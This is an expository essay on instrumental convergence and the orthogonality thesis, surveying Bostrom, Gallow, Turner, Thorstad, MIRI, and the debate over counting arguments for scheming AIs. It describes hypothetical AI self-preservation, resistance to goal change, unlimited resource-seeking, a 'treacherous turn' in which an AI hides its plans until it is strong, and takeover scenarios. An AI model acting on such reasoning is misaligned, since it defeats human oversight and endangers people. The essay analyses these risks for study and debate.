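According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels.

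Sharadin (2024) points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that moral philosophers had already argued in a similar way. On a common reading, Kant held that people of limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom reaches a worrying conclusion with this kind of argument, unlike the reassuring ones these philosophers drew.

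He names five convergent goals, starting with self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Bostrom thinks the survival of a particular body or program may matter little to software that can copy itself. What matters more is that something goes on pursuing the goal. This leads to goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being changed: it will do more for those goals in future if it still has them. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that an agent which drops a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has.)

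Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking takes time and effort, and an agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need much intelligence of its own. An agent may also give up intelligence it no longer needs, as the sea squirt does. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

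The last two are better technology, which gets more of what the agent wants out of the same materials, and resources, which are the materials themselves. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have reason to keep acquiring resources, though people often stop once they have enough and an agent with no interest in social status might seem likely to stop even sooner. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and launching a single self-reproducing space probe could start the colonisation of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to build computers that plan the planet's affairs or defences that protect it.

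### Acting now or gathering first

Suppose an agent can spend what it has on its goal at once, which yields 100 units of whatever it wants. Or it can gather resources first, which yields 1,000 units with probability 0.9 and nothing if the attempt fails. If each unit is worth one point to the agent, the expected utilities are:

acting now = 100

gathering first = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900

A paperclip maximiser that can make 100 paperclips now, or an expected 900 if it gathers resources first, will gather the resources. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi will make the same choice if it faces the same numbers. An observer can predict this choice without knowing which agent it is, because the comparison is the same whether the agent counts paperclips or digits.

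If gathering succeeds with probability p, it is worth 1,000 × p, which is more than 100 only when p is above 0.1. If the chance of success is 0.05, gathering is worth 50 and both agents act at once. So the observer doesn't need to know the goal, but he needs to know the odds and how much the extra resources would multiply the result. The threshold rises if the agent cares less about each additional unit. Suppose it values a quantity at its square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 points and 1,000 are worth about 31.6. It still gathers when the probability is 0.9, but its threshold is about 0.32 instead of 0.1.

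All these agents want more of something. The table includes some goals of other kinds.

| Final goal | Act now | Gather first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible (1 point each) | 100 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | Gather |
| As many digits of pi as possible (1 point each) | 100 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | Gather |
| At least 100 paperclips (1 point if achieved) | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Act |
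| 100 paperclips by tonight, when gathering takes a week (1 point if achieved) | 1 | 0 | Act |
| Leave the surrounding resources untouched (1 point if achieved) | 1 | 0 | Act |

An agent that wants only 100 paperclips gains nothing from a larger pile, so it avoids the risk of pursuing one. An urgent goal can also leave an agent with no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Doing either would only make that person wait longer.

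Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources without limit. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has apparently made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and a recount, with any repairs, would raise that to 99.9 per cent. If success is worth one point, the recount is worth 0.009 of a point, so the agent has reason to do it if it has no better use for its time. The next recount might be worth 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so after making the paperclips the agent could go on acquiring resources for ever to run more tests.

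Bostrom adds the condition that the agent gives up nothing it values by acquiring the resources. In this version, a penalty of 0.001 of a point per recount would stop it after the first one. The example shows that an agent with a small goal can still have large ambitions, but it depends on the agent maximising expected utility exactly and having nothing else it would rather do or avoid.

### Aims without actions

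The thesis also depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom's strongest claims concern a "singleton", here a superintelligence with no serious rivals that can decide by itself what happens in the world. An agent without the technology to exploit new resources with little effort may do better to use what it has. One that starts late may find that competitors have taken everything within reach. Bostrom says people do not fully understand how a superintelligence should act if it suspects that others like it exist, and that this may qualify his examples in important ways.

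Even where a convergent reason clearly applies, he does not claim that it makes the agent's behaviour easy to predict. A superintelligence could pursue resources or security through clever and counterintuitive plans, possibly using physical phenomena that nobody has discovered. He says we can predict that it would pursue the convergent goals and use them for its final goal, but "not the specific actions that the agent would take". Similarly, the passenger can expect a stop for fuel without knowing which petrol station the driver will choose, though a superintelligence might get what it needs in ways we would not recognise.

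This makes the prediction less useful than the one about Kasparov. The weak player knew exactly which final positions would count as a win, but someone who expects a superintelligence to seek "resources" doesn't know which materials it will find useful or how much of them it will consider worth acquiring.

### Good predictors agree and good steerers need not

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the division in 2025 in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes instead of others, and argue that one leaves a mind more freedom than the other.

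There is essentially one way to be good at prediction, because there is only one reality to check predictions against. A fair scoring rule should reward an AI for reporting the probabilities it believes. Suppose an AI gives probabilities for tomorrow's weather and gets a reward equal to the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it thinks rain has an 80 per cent chance and reports that, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The source gives 0.64, apparently because it leaves out the last term.) If it exaggerates and reports 100 per cent, its average reward rises to 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, the AI does best on average by reporting exactly 80 per cent, and reporting 100 per cent brings an infinite penalty if the day stays dry. Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithm has the advantage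 that the total score is the same whether "blue or grey?" and "wet or dry?" are treated as two questions or as one with four answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they get better at predicting, but two minds that are excellent at steering can still go to different places. Generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob prefers the reverse, we need to know which of them ordered a pineapple pizza to judge that person's competence from the order.

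They support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities can be more or less accurate, but the theorem allows any utilities. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes at a low price because he believes this, his failure at steering has made his prediction less accurate, and he misses a meal he would have enjoyed.

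Engineers may be able to correct an AI's false predictions just by adding data and computing power, since the world supplies the right answers, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. *If Anyone Builds It* also notes that some steering skills are useful whatever the destination, as driving lessons are, and this description fits the convergent goals well.

The restatement lets an observer say that the superior mind's beliefs will be accurate without knowing what they are, just as he could say that Kasparov would play well. Good predictors agree with one another, but the observer is too poor a predictor to arrive at the same forecasts. The theorem describes how an efficient agent behaves, so it doesn't show that the agent contains separate parts for beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that good prediction itself takes steering, since a physicist has to plan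 experiments and find stronger magnets when the first ones are too weak.

### If the goals are drawn at random

Gallow first objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something if it would be useful to the agent. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Defenders sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

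He then tests the thesis directly by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires he represents by giving a number to every complete way the world could be. To represent total ignorance of her desires, he draws the numbers at random. He expects no world to satisfy her more than any other, treats high and low scores symmetrically, and assumes that learning her score for one world reveals nothing about her score for any other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly uses a "random agent" with a randomly generated utility function, and calls an instrumental goal convergent if such an agent is likely to choose the options that serve it.

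Under Gallow's assumptions, in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If she had only the two options in the worked example, an observer should give each even odds. The paperclip maximiser gathered resources because it preferred 1,000 paperclips to 100, but Sia's desires are random, so she might like the world with 100 paperclips best. She might also dislike the gathering itself, as an agent devoted to pi might dislike interrupting its calculations. Gallow thinks the model should allow for this because real agents can care about how things come about.

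One of the three biases that survive in Gallow's analysis is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one certain world gets that world's score, which may be extreme, while an act that might lead to any of many worlds gets an average of their scores, which tends to be middling. For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected utility of an act with four equally likely results varies half as much as that of an act with one certain result. When there are several acts to choose from, the chosen act usually has an extreme score. The effect is limited, since Gallow also proves that every act on a menu of n has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

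Sia is also biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom thought, but there are exceptions. Gallow describes two buttons, each of which would give Sia the sole aim of pressing the other one as often as possible. If she now wants to press the left button as often as possible, the best way to achieve this is to let her aim change, because pressing the left button makes her want to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left one again.

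The last bias is towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where she can pick from three. If all four outcomes have independent random scores, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. This bias comes closest to what Bostrom had in mind, since resources often give an agent more options. But Gallow does not think it is a bias towards survival, resources or power, although it may favour the same choice in particular decisions. He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly at best.

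Gallow's result weakens the claim that convergence holds even if people know nothing about an agent's goals. It is less relevant to the machines people will actually build, because nobody would deliberately build an AI that ranked entire worlds at random. People often give machines goals of increasing something, such as profit or computing speed, and the worked example applies to those goals. But then the prediction relies on knowing something about the goals.

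### Counting goals and reaching them

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their theorem with a small virtual environment. On its first move, an agent can enter the left-hand room, enter the right-hand room, or shut down permanently. The right-hand room offers the most paths, and shutdown offers only one.

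Turner and colleagues start with any assignment of rewards to the states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among them. They prove, roughly, that at least as many shuffles favour the option with more paths as favour the one with fewer. Thorstad's example has eight states, with shutdown worth 3 points and every other state worth 2 or less, so the agent shuts down. But the 3 could be assigned to any of the eight states, and most shuffles make one of the rooms more attractive than shutdown. "Power" in this theorem means being well placed to get whatever earns reward, so an agent whose goal is to save the whales could seek it.

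Thorstad replies that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values doesn't tell us how likely the agent is to end up with each arrangement. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done to her doesn't make it more likely. An AI's training might likewise make some arrangements of its values far more likely than others.

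Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how the problem divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. A defender might reply that the outside world contains far more outcomes worth distinguishing than Dreamland could. That may be true, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about, and counting states was supposed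 to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### Agents with more than one goal

Every agent in the table had a single goal, but most agents we know of have several. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that convergence arguments usually assume a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals, whereas evolved agents such as humans do not have a single utility function. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

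The expected-utility sum can include a second goal. Suppose gathering resources means taking them from people, and the agent dislikes harming people enough to subtract 850 points. Gathering is now worth 900 − 850 = 50, while acting at once is worth 100. The agent still has the convergent reason to gather resources, but the other goal outweighs it. If the dislike subtracted only 500 points, gathering would be worth 400 and the agent would still do it. So to predict what such an agent will do, an observer needs to know how strong its other goals are, as well as whether resources would be useful to it.

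### Promotion, and the charge of incoherence

Sharadin asks what it takes to promote a goal, which most versions of the argument take for granted. He reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning from two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do anything that promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. It follows that almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise.

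If promoting a goal means making success more probable, we need a baseline for comparison, and each of three possible baselines fails in some cases. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when it is the only thing that would work. In Sharadin's example, Artie has applied for a university job and will get it by doing nothing more, but any further action, even following up on the application, will lead to rejection. The second baseline is what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose a letter to either the department chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and Artie will write to one if not the other. Writing to the chair then guarantees success without making it any more probable. The third baseline is the chance of success just before the action. Suppose Artie now wants tenure and has a 91 per cent chance of getting it, because Artie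 is very likely to publish regularly. Publishing only now and then would lower the chance to 75 per cent, so on this account it works against the goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing, which gives a chance of 0.1 per cent.

Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. In the worked example, gathering on a large scale first has an expected yield of 900 units, which is better than acting now. But a third option, gathering a modest amount, yields 950 units with probability 0.99, an expected 940.5. Whether large-scale gathering promotes the goal therefore depends on whether it is compared with acting now or with modest gathering. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor a rival one, based on how well an action "fits" a goal, supports Bostrom's argument, and that "we needn't be scared", at least not by instrumental convergence.

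That seems too reassuring. An agent that maximises expected utility can compare its options without a concept of promotion, and an observer who knows the options can make the same comparison. If the best option involves taking nearly everything, it is little comfort that a philosopher can't say whether doing so promotes the goal in general. But Sharadin is right that "resources are useful" doesn't tell us how extreme acquisition compares with moderate acquisition. To compare them, we have to specify the alternatives.

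Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong essay published in October, arguing that instrumental convergence belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was evidence, that have rarely come true. In Arepo's view, its definition has been so murky that it may not have predicted anything about the real world, and on the best interpretation it does much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Arepo suspects that nobody can repair the definition and would replace the concept with a framework more grounded in evidence. Arepo also objects that forecasts of AI takeover rely far too heavily on an informal philosophical statement.

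"Incoherent" is too strong a word for the basic idea, since the choice between acting now and gathering resources first makes sense, and Gallow, Turner and the other formal writers have each given convergence a precise meaning. But their meanings and results differ, which supports the complaint about murkiness. Arepo's doubt about whether the thesis predicts anything is harder to dismiss, because if an AI with an unknown goal fails to gather resources, a defender can always say that the odds were poor, the drawbacks were too great or the goal was one of the exceptions. Kasparov's admirer had no such excuses if Kasparov lost. To take a comparable risk of being wrong, a forecaster would have to say in advance what options an AI has, what it stands to gain from each, and which kinds of goal the forecast covers.

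## What does the division contribute to the argument for existential risk?

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could destroy humanity combines the convergent goals with the orthogonality thesis and a claim about power. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives it in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a big enough lead over everyone else to take control of the world. What happened next would depend on its goals.
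2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can assume that the machine would have the values people associate with wisdom.
3. An agent with almost any final goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself.
4. People might be a threat to the machine, and their bodies and everything they live on are resources.
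5. So humanity could easily become extinct soon afterwards.

Bostrom words this cautiously. In *Superintelligence* he writes that the machine "might" get the advantage, that we "cannot blithely assume" its values are good, and that extinction "could easily" follow. But he opens the next chapter by asking what to do if catastrophe is the "default outcome". That is a stronger claim, because a default is what happens unless somebody prevents it.

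Müller and Cannon's version of the argument also has orthogonality as its second premise, but it concludes only that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks this version captures an important part of how many researchers see the danger. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, lists a proposition missing from the five steps above, that the machine's goals are likely to conflict with humanity's. It then sets this proposition aside to examine other parts of the argument, including how quickly a machine could improve itself. The proposition does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, so it needs its own argument.

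### Choosing a goal, wishing for one, growing one

Bostrom made much of this argument in 2003. He thought a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, and that the last stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. The designers would specify the machine's original motivations, so he advised specifying friendly ones. He did not yet have a general list of convergent goals, though he expected a paperclip maximiser to resist any attempt to change its goal.

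By 2014 Bostrom was more worried that designers would try to specify a good goal and fail. Much of his chapter lists goals that sound sensible but go wrong. An AI with the goal of avoiding the pangs of a bad conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt. Another, with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computers to work on it. A machine that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success could still take over everything, because that might be the first such plan it thinks of. Bostrom says it is much easier to convince yourself that you have found a safe goal than to find one, though he does not say that every goal is unsafe.

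*The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), distinguishes outer alignment, picking the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, getting any particular goal into the AI at all. It treats inner alignment as the more immediate problem. Companies "grow" their AIs by training neural networks, and in MIRI's view this gives them no reliable way to install a goal or to check that it is there. On this view, developers don't yet face the danger of an AI pursuing a badly specified goal they gave it, because they can't reliably give it one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively soon.

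MIRI doesn't name the orthogonality thesis in its statement. It comes closest when it remarks that docility and agreement about goals "don't come for free with high capability levels". It spends much more time arguing that a superintelligence would pursue goals at all, which Bostrom mostly takes for granted in his argument. According to MIRI, solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since a machine that has to finish a huge engineering project must keep returning to its target whenever something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plans at once when an opponent blocks them but always playing to win.

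### The hope that a wise machine would be kind

The division between means and ends removes any guarantee that a wise machine will be kind, though such a machine might still be kind. Many people would expect a mind wise enough to cure cancer to be wise enough not to kill anyone. In 2003 Bostrom partly agreed, saying that a superintelligence could easily be better than we are at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. But a machine that can predict what people will call good, like Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, might use this ability only to get round their objections.

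Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, tested whether people do infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine studies, registering their plans in advance, and report a total of 3,895 participants. (The sample sizes they list for the separate studies add up to 3,913.)

Four of the studies were pilots, and in all four people thought that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. In one, 331 people read experts' optimistic or pessimistic views on how intelligent AI would become. In another, 374 people read about an AI that was good or bad at a task in vaccine research. This test mixed intelligence with morality, because helping to make vaccines sounds good as well as clever. The other two pilots, with 362 and 332 people, described an ordinary AI and then a breakthrough that greatly increased either its intelligence or its morality.

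The five main studies used general descriptions of intelligence and compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

| Study | Participants | What participants read | Effect of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | The agent is very high or very low in intelligence (or in morality) | Higher ratings of morality (ηp² = 0.11) |
| 1b | 739 | A breakthrough makes an unintelligent agent superhumanly intelligent (or an immoral one moral) | Morality up by about 0.2 points out of 7 for Tom and 1.1 for the AI |
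| 2a | 353 | As in 1a, but intelligence means only skill at achieving goals | Higher moral competence (ηp² = 0.50) and moral motivation (ηp² = 0.16) |
| 2b | 362 | As in 1b, with the same narrow meaning | Higher moral motivation (d = 1.07 for the AI, 0.56 for Tom) |
| 3 | 365 | As in 2b, with direct questions about what the breakthrough would change | Higher moral competence (d = 1.25 for both) and moral motivation (d = 0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for Tom) |

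Partial eta squared (ηp²) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, setting aside what the other factors explain. So the difference in intelligence explained about 11 per cent of that variation in Study 1a. Cohen's d expresses a change as a number of standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 or more is large.

The later studies matter most here because they separate moral competence from moral motivation. Myers and Everett define moral competence as knowing moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why. They define moral motivation as wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. We can reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to be more morally competent, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Participants also expected more intelligent agents to be more morally motivated, although they were told to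 think only of an agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it had.

Participants were less consistent about danger. In Study 3 they expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46), so people may find a clever machine reassuring and alarming at once. In Study 2b they thought the more intelligent AI was slightly less dangerous (d = −0.17), and in Studies 1a and 2a intelligence did not significantly affect how dangerous the AI seemed.

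The participants were mostly British and answered questions about an imaginary machine. A rating can also rise and still be low. In the breakthrough studies the agent started out very unintelligent, and someone might reasonably think that such an agent worries little about harm because it doesn't notice any. Myers and Everett add that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements, which they attribute mainly to deliberate safety training. If so, the participants' rule of thumb works today but would stop working if companies did less safety training.

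Bostrom imagined the public drawing the same inference from experience. As driverless cars and military robots get smarter, they have fewer accidents, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI that behaved well while it was weak begins to pursue its own goal openly once it is strong enough. Its goal need not have changed. For example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first do so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, but it keeps the idea to itself if it is not yet strong enough to get away with it.

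### Could a machine with a foolish goal be dangerous?

A foolish goal does not make a machine less powerful, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of the Dyson spheres. A machine that can plan a campaign, design weapons and win people's trust is dangerous whatever its goal.

MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that the scientists could not invent things ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It still expects them to beat us, for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

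The division does not supply this power. Stockfish can beat any human at chess while running on a laptop, but it is no threat to anyone. The argument needs a form of instrumental reason that is broad enough to win a conflict with humanity but leaves the machine's final goal unchanged. Müller and Cannon deny that one kind of intelligence can do both, and they say the argument shifts between two meanings of "intelligence".

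### Harm without malice

MIRI still thinks the danger lies in a superintelligence's indifference to people, as it did when it was called the Singularity Institute. Builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it. A superintelligence could kill people to use what they depend on, or to stop them from building a rival machine. It could also kill them as a side effect, if its factories spread so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months. The machine might profit from trading with us, but that would not keep us safe. Horses were useful to people until cars replaced them, and then people turned the surplus horses into glue.

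Bostrom describes another harm of this kind, which he calls "mind crime", that would take place inside the machine. To learn more about human psychology, the machine might run trillions of detailed, possibly conscious simulations of people and delete them when it had finished, much as laboratories kill their rats.

People often cause harm without malice. A chemical works can poison a river even though nobody there wants dead fish. In such cases we usually hope that the people responsible will stop once they find out, or that someone will make them. A superintelligence would know about the harm from the beginning, and if it had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it stop. The division explains why knowing might make no difference to it. Unless it has a goal that gives people's deaths some weight, the fact that they will die is just more information to use in planning. But even a modest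 goal of this kind might be enough to protect us, as with the agent in the earlier example that disliked taking things from people.

### Taking the orthogonality thesis out

Suppose the orthogonality thesis is false because any superintelligence would care about human beings enough to override its other goals. It might still take control of the world and gather enormous resources, but it would use them for our benefit. The argument for existential risk would then fail, even if its claims about power and convergent goals are true.

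But the thesis would also be false if every superintelligence ended up wanting only to do mathematics. We would then be in more danger than if it were true, because nobody could build a kind superintelligence even by trying. The argument for existential risk needs only the claim that a superintelligence could have at least one dangerous goal. A critic who finds exceptions to the thesis, such as the overcomplicated goals that Armstrong left out, doesn't weaken the argument unless they also show that great intelligence rules out the dangerous goals in particular.

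The orthogonality thesis is not enough by itself to establish existential risk either. Without convergent goals, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might do so without interfering with us. If it were not very powerful, people could switch it off when it misbehaved.

### From "could" to "probably will"

Even with every premise in place, the argument leaves a probability blank. Suppose a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and suppose one with dangerous goals would then wipe us out 90 per cent of the time. The chance of extinction is

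0.5 × (chance that its goals are dangerous) × 0.9

The result is 0.0045 if the chance of dangerous goals is 1 per cent, and 0.405 if it is 90 per cent. The orthogonality thesis is equally compatible with both chances. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, thinks that the bad outcome is very improbable and that fear of it should not delay the benefits of AI. He could hold this view and still agree completely with MIRI about which minds are possible.

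Some critics therefore accuse the thesis's defenders of proving a weak claim and then using a strong one. The weak claim is that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. The strong claim is that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, so a superintelligence's goals are effectively a random draw from an enormous range. They say that defenders present the strong claim to sceptics who doubt that AI will turn out hostile, then retreat to the weak one if the sceptics attack it. Philosophers call this manoeuvre a motte and bailey, after the medieval castle whose occupants lived in a courtyard that was hard to defend and retreated to a tower when attacked.

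The weak claim doesn't imply the strong one. Any shoe size can go with any level of reading skill, but in a primary school the children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Intelligence and good goals could also go together, because the people most able to build a very intelligent machine don't want it to kill them and may succeed in preventing that.

The word "orthogonal" makes the confusion more likely, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) first defines the thesis as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. It then says that, if this is correct, we should not expect any correlation between a machine's intelligence and how well it shares our values. Myers and Everett are more careful and say that the thesis allows a positive correlation. Yet a little later they take Armstrong's version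 to mean that an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which again rules out a correlation.

The charge is fair against anyone who quotes the thesis as if it settled how likely a bad outcome is. It is less fair to Bostrom's book as a whole. He says in the preface that we could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, and he argues separately, with a catalogue of goals gone wrong, that this would be hard. MIRI also has a separate argument, about training. These arguments might be mistaken, but they are about how likely a bad outcome is.

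### Counting the possible goals

A third way to fill in the blank is to count possible goals. The earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that "most goals" would put an agent at odds with human interests, and MIRI repeats the claim in 2025. We can't predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but this is no reason to think a good outcome as likely as a bad one. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but the chance of winning isn't 50 per cent, because most tickets lose. According to MIRI, most possible goals would similarly lead to a bad outcome.

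*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the case of AI, most of the disagreement is about whether we have such a reason.

The most closely argued version concerns "schemers", which are AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, observes that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the training, because any such goal would give it a reason to behave well. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. The "strict" version concludes that training will probably produce a schemer,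 because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He also warns that "counting" is a loose word, because the range of possible goals looks infinite. The argument therefore needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each part of the range gets.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Suppose a neural network has to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and its trainers show it the answers to six. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the other four that fit the training, and only one gets them all right. If we go by counting, we should expect the network to get at least one wrong. For realistic tasks, the odds look hopeless. One experiment trained a network on 992 of the 100 million sums of two numbers below 10,000. The number of ways to answer the remaining sums has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those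 ways are mostly wrong. But networks do learn to do sums that were not in their training.

Bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training examples but only about as accurate as guessing on new ones. In one experiment, ordinary training passed near many such networks and still arrived at one that got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right.

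Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50 per cent chance. MIRI avoids that mistake by counting tickets instead. This is right for a lottery, because the organisers make sure every ticket has the same chance, but nobody has arranged for training to give every goal the same chance. Thorstad objected in the same way to counting how many rearrangements of an agent's values would make it seek power.

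### A slot for the goal

Belrose and Pope also suspect that people who make counting arguments are imagining a mind with a "goal slot" that could hold any goal, attached to an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. If AIs were built like that, counting the possible goals might make some sense. This picture treats the means-ends division as a description of how the mind is built, which goes beyond the orthogonality thesis.

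They doubt that training would produce such a design. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual goal, and a network usually does better if all of it learns the task together. They prefer to say that an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that we describe it as having a goal when this sums up its behaviour well. On that view, we would predict an AI's goals by looking at the behaviour in its training data.

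Belrose and Pope's example is a hospital computer that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The computer seems to have the goal of avoiding lawsuits. If it searched through more and more plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to find ones that exploit quirks in the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. This would make the hospital terrible, but they would not expect the computer to scheme, for example by blackmailing the administrators. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

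### Weighing instead of counting

Several commenters replied that a sensible counting argument never gave every possibility equal weight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are closely connected. A simple rule fixes only some of a network's settings and leaves the rest free to take any value, so more networks carry out a simple rule than a complicated one. The parody therefore fails if we count networks instead of rules, because we should then expect networks to learn addition, which is simpler than a table of random answers.

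The same weighting can still favour bad goals. Suppose, as with AIXI, that a goal that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−n. The goal the designers intended takes 12 bits, and there are 1,000 bad goals of 20 bits each. The intended goal gets a weight of 1/4,096, and the bad goals together get about 1/1,049. Each bad goal is far less likely than the intended one, but together they are almost four times as likely. The intended goal has about a 20 per cent chance, compared with 1 in 1,001 if every goal had equal weight. If there were only 100 bad goals, its chance would be about 72 per cent. The chance of a good goal therefore also depends on how complicated good goals are and how many bad ones there are at each level of complexity.

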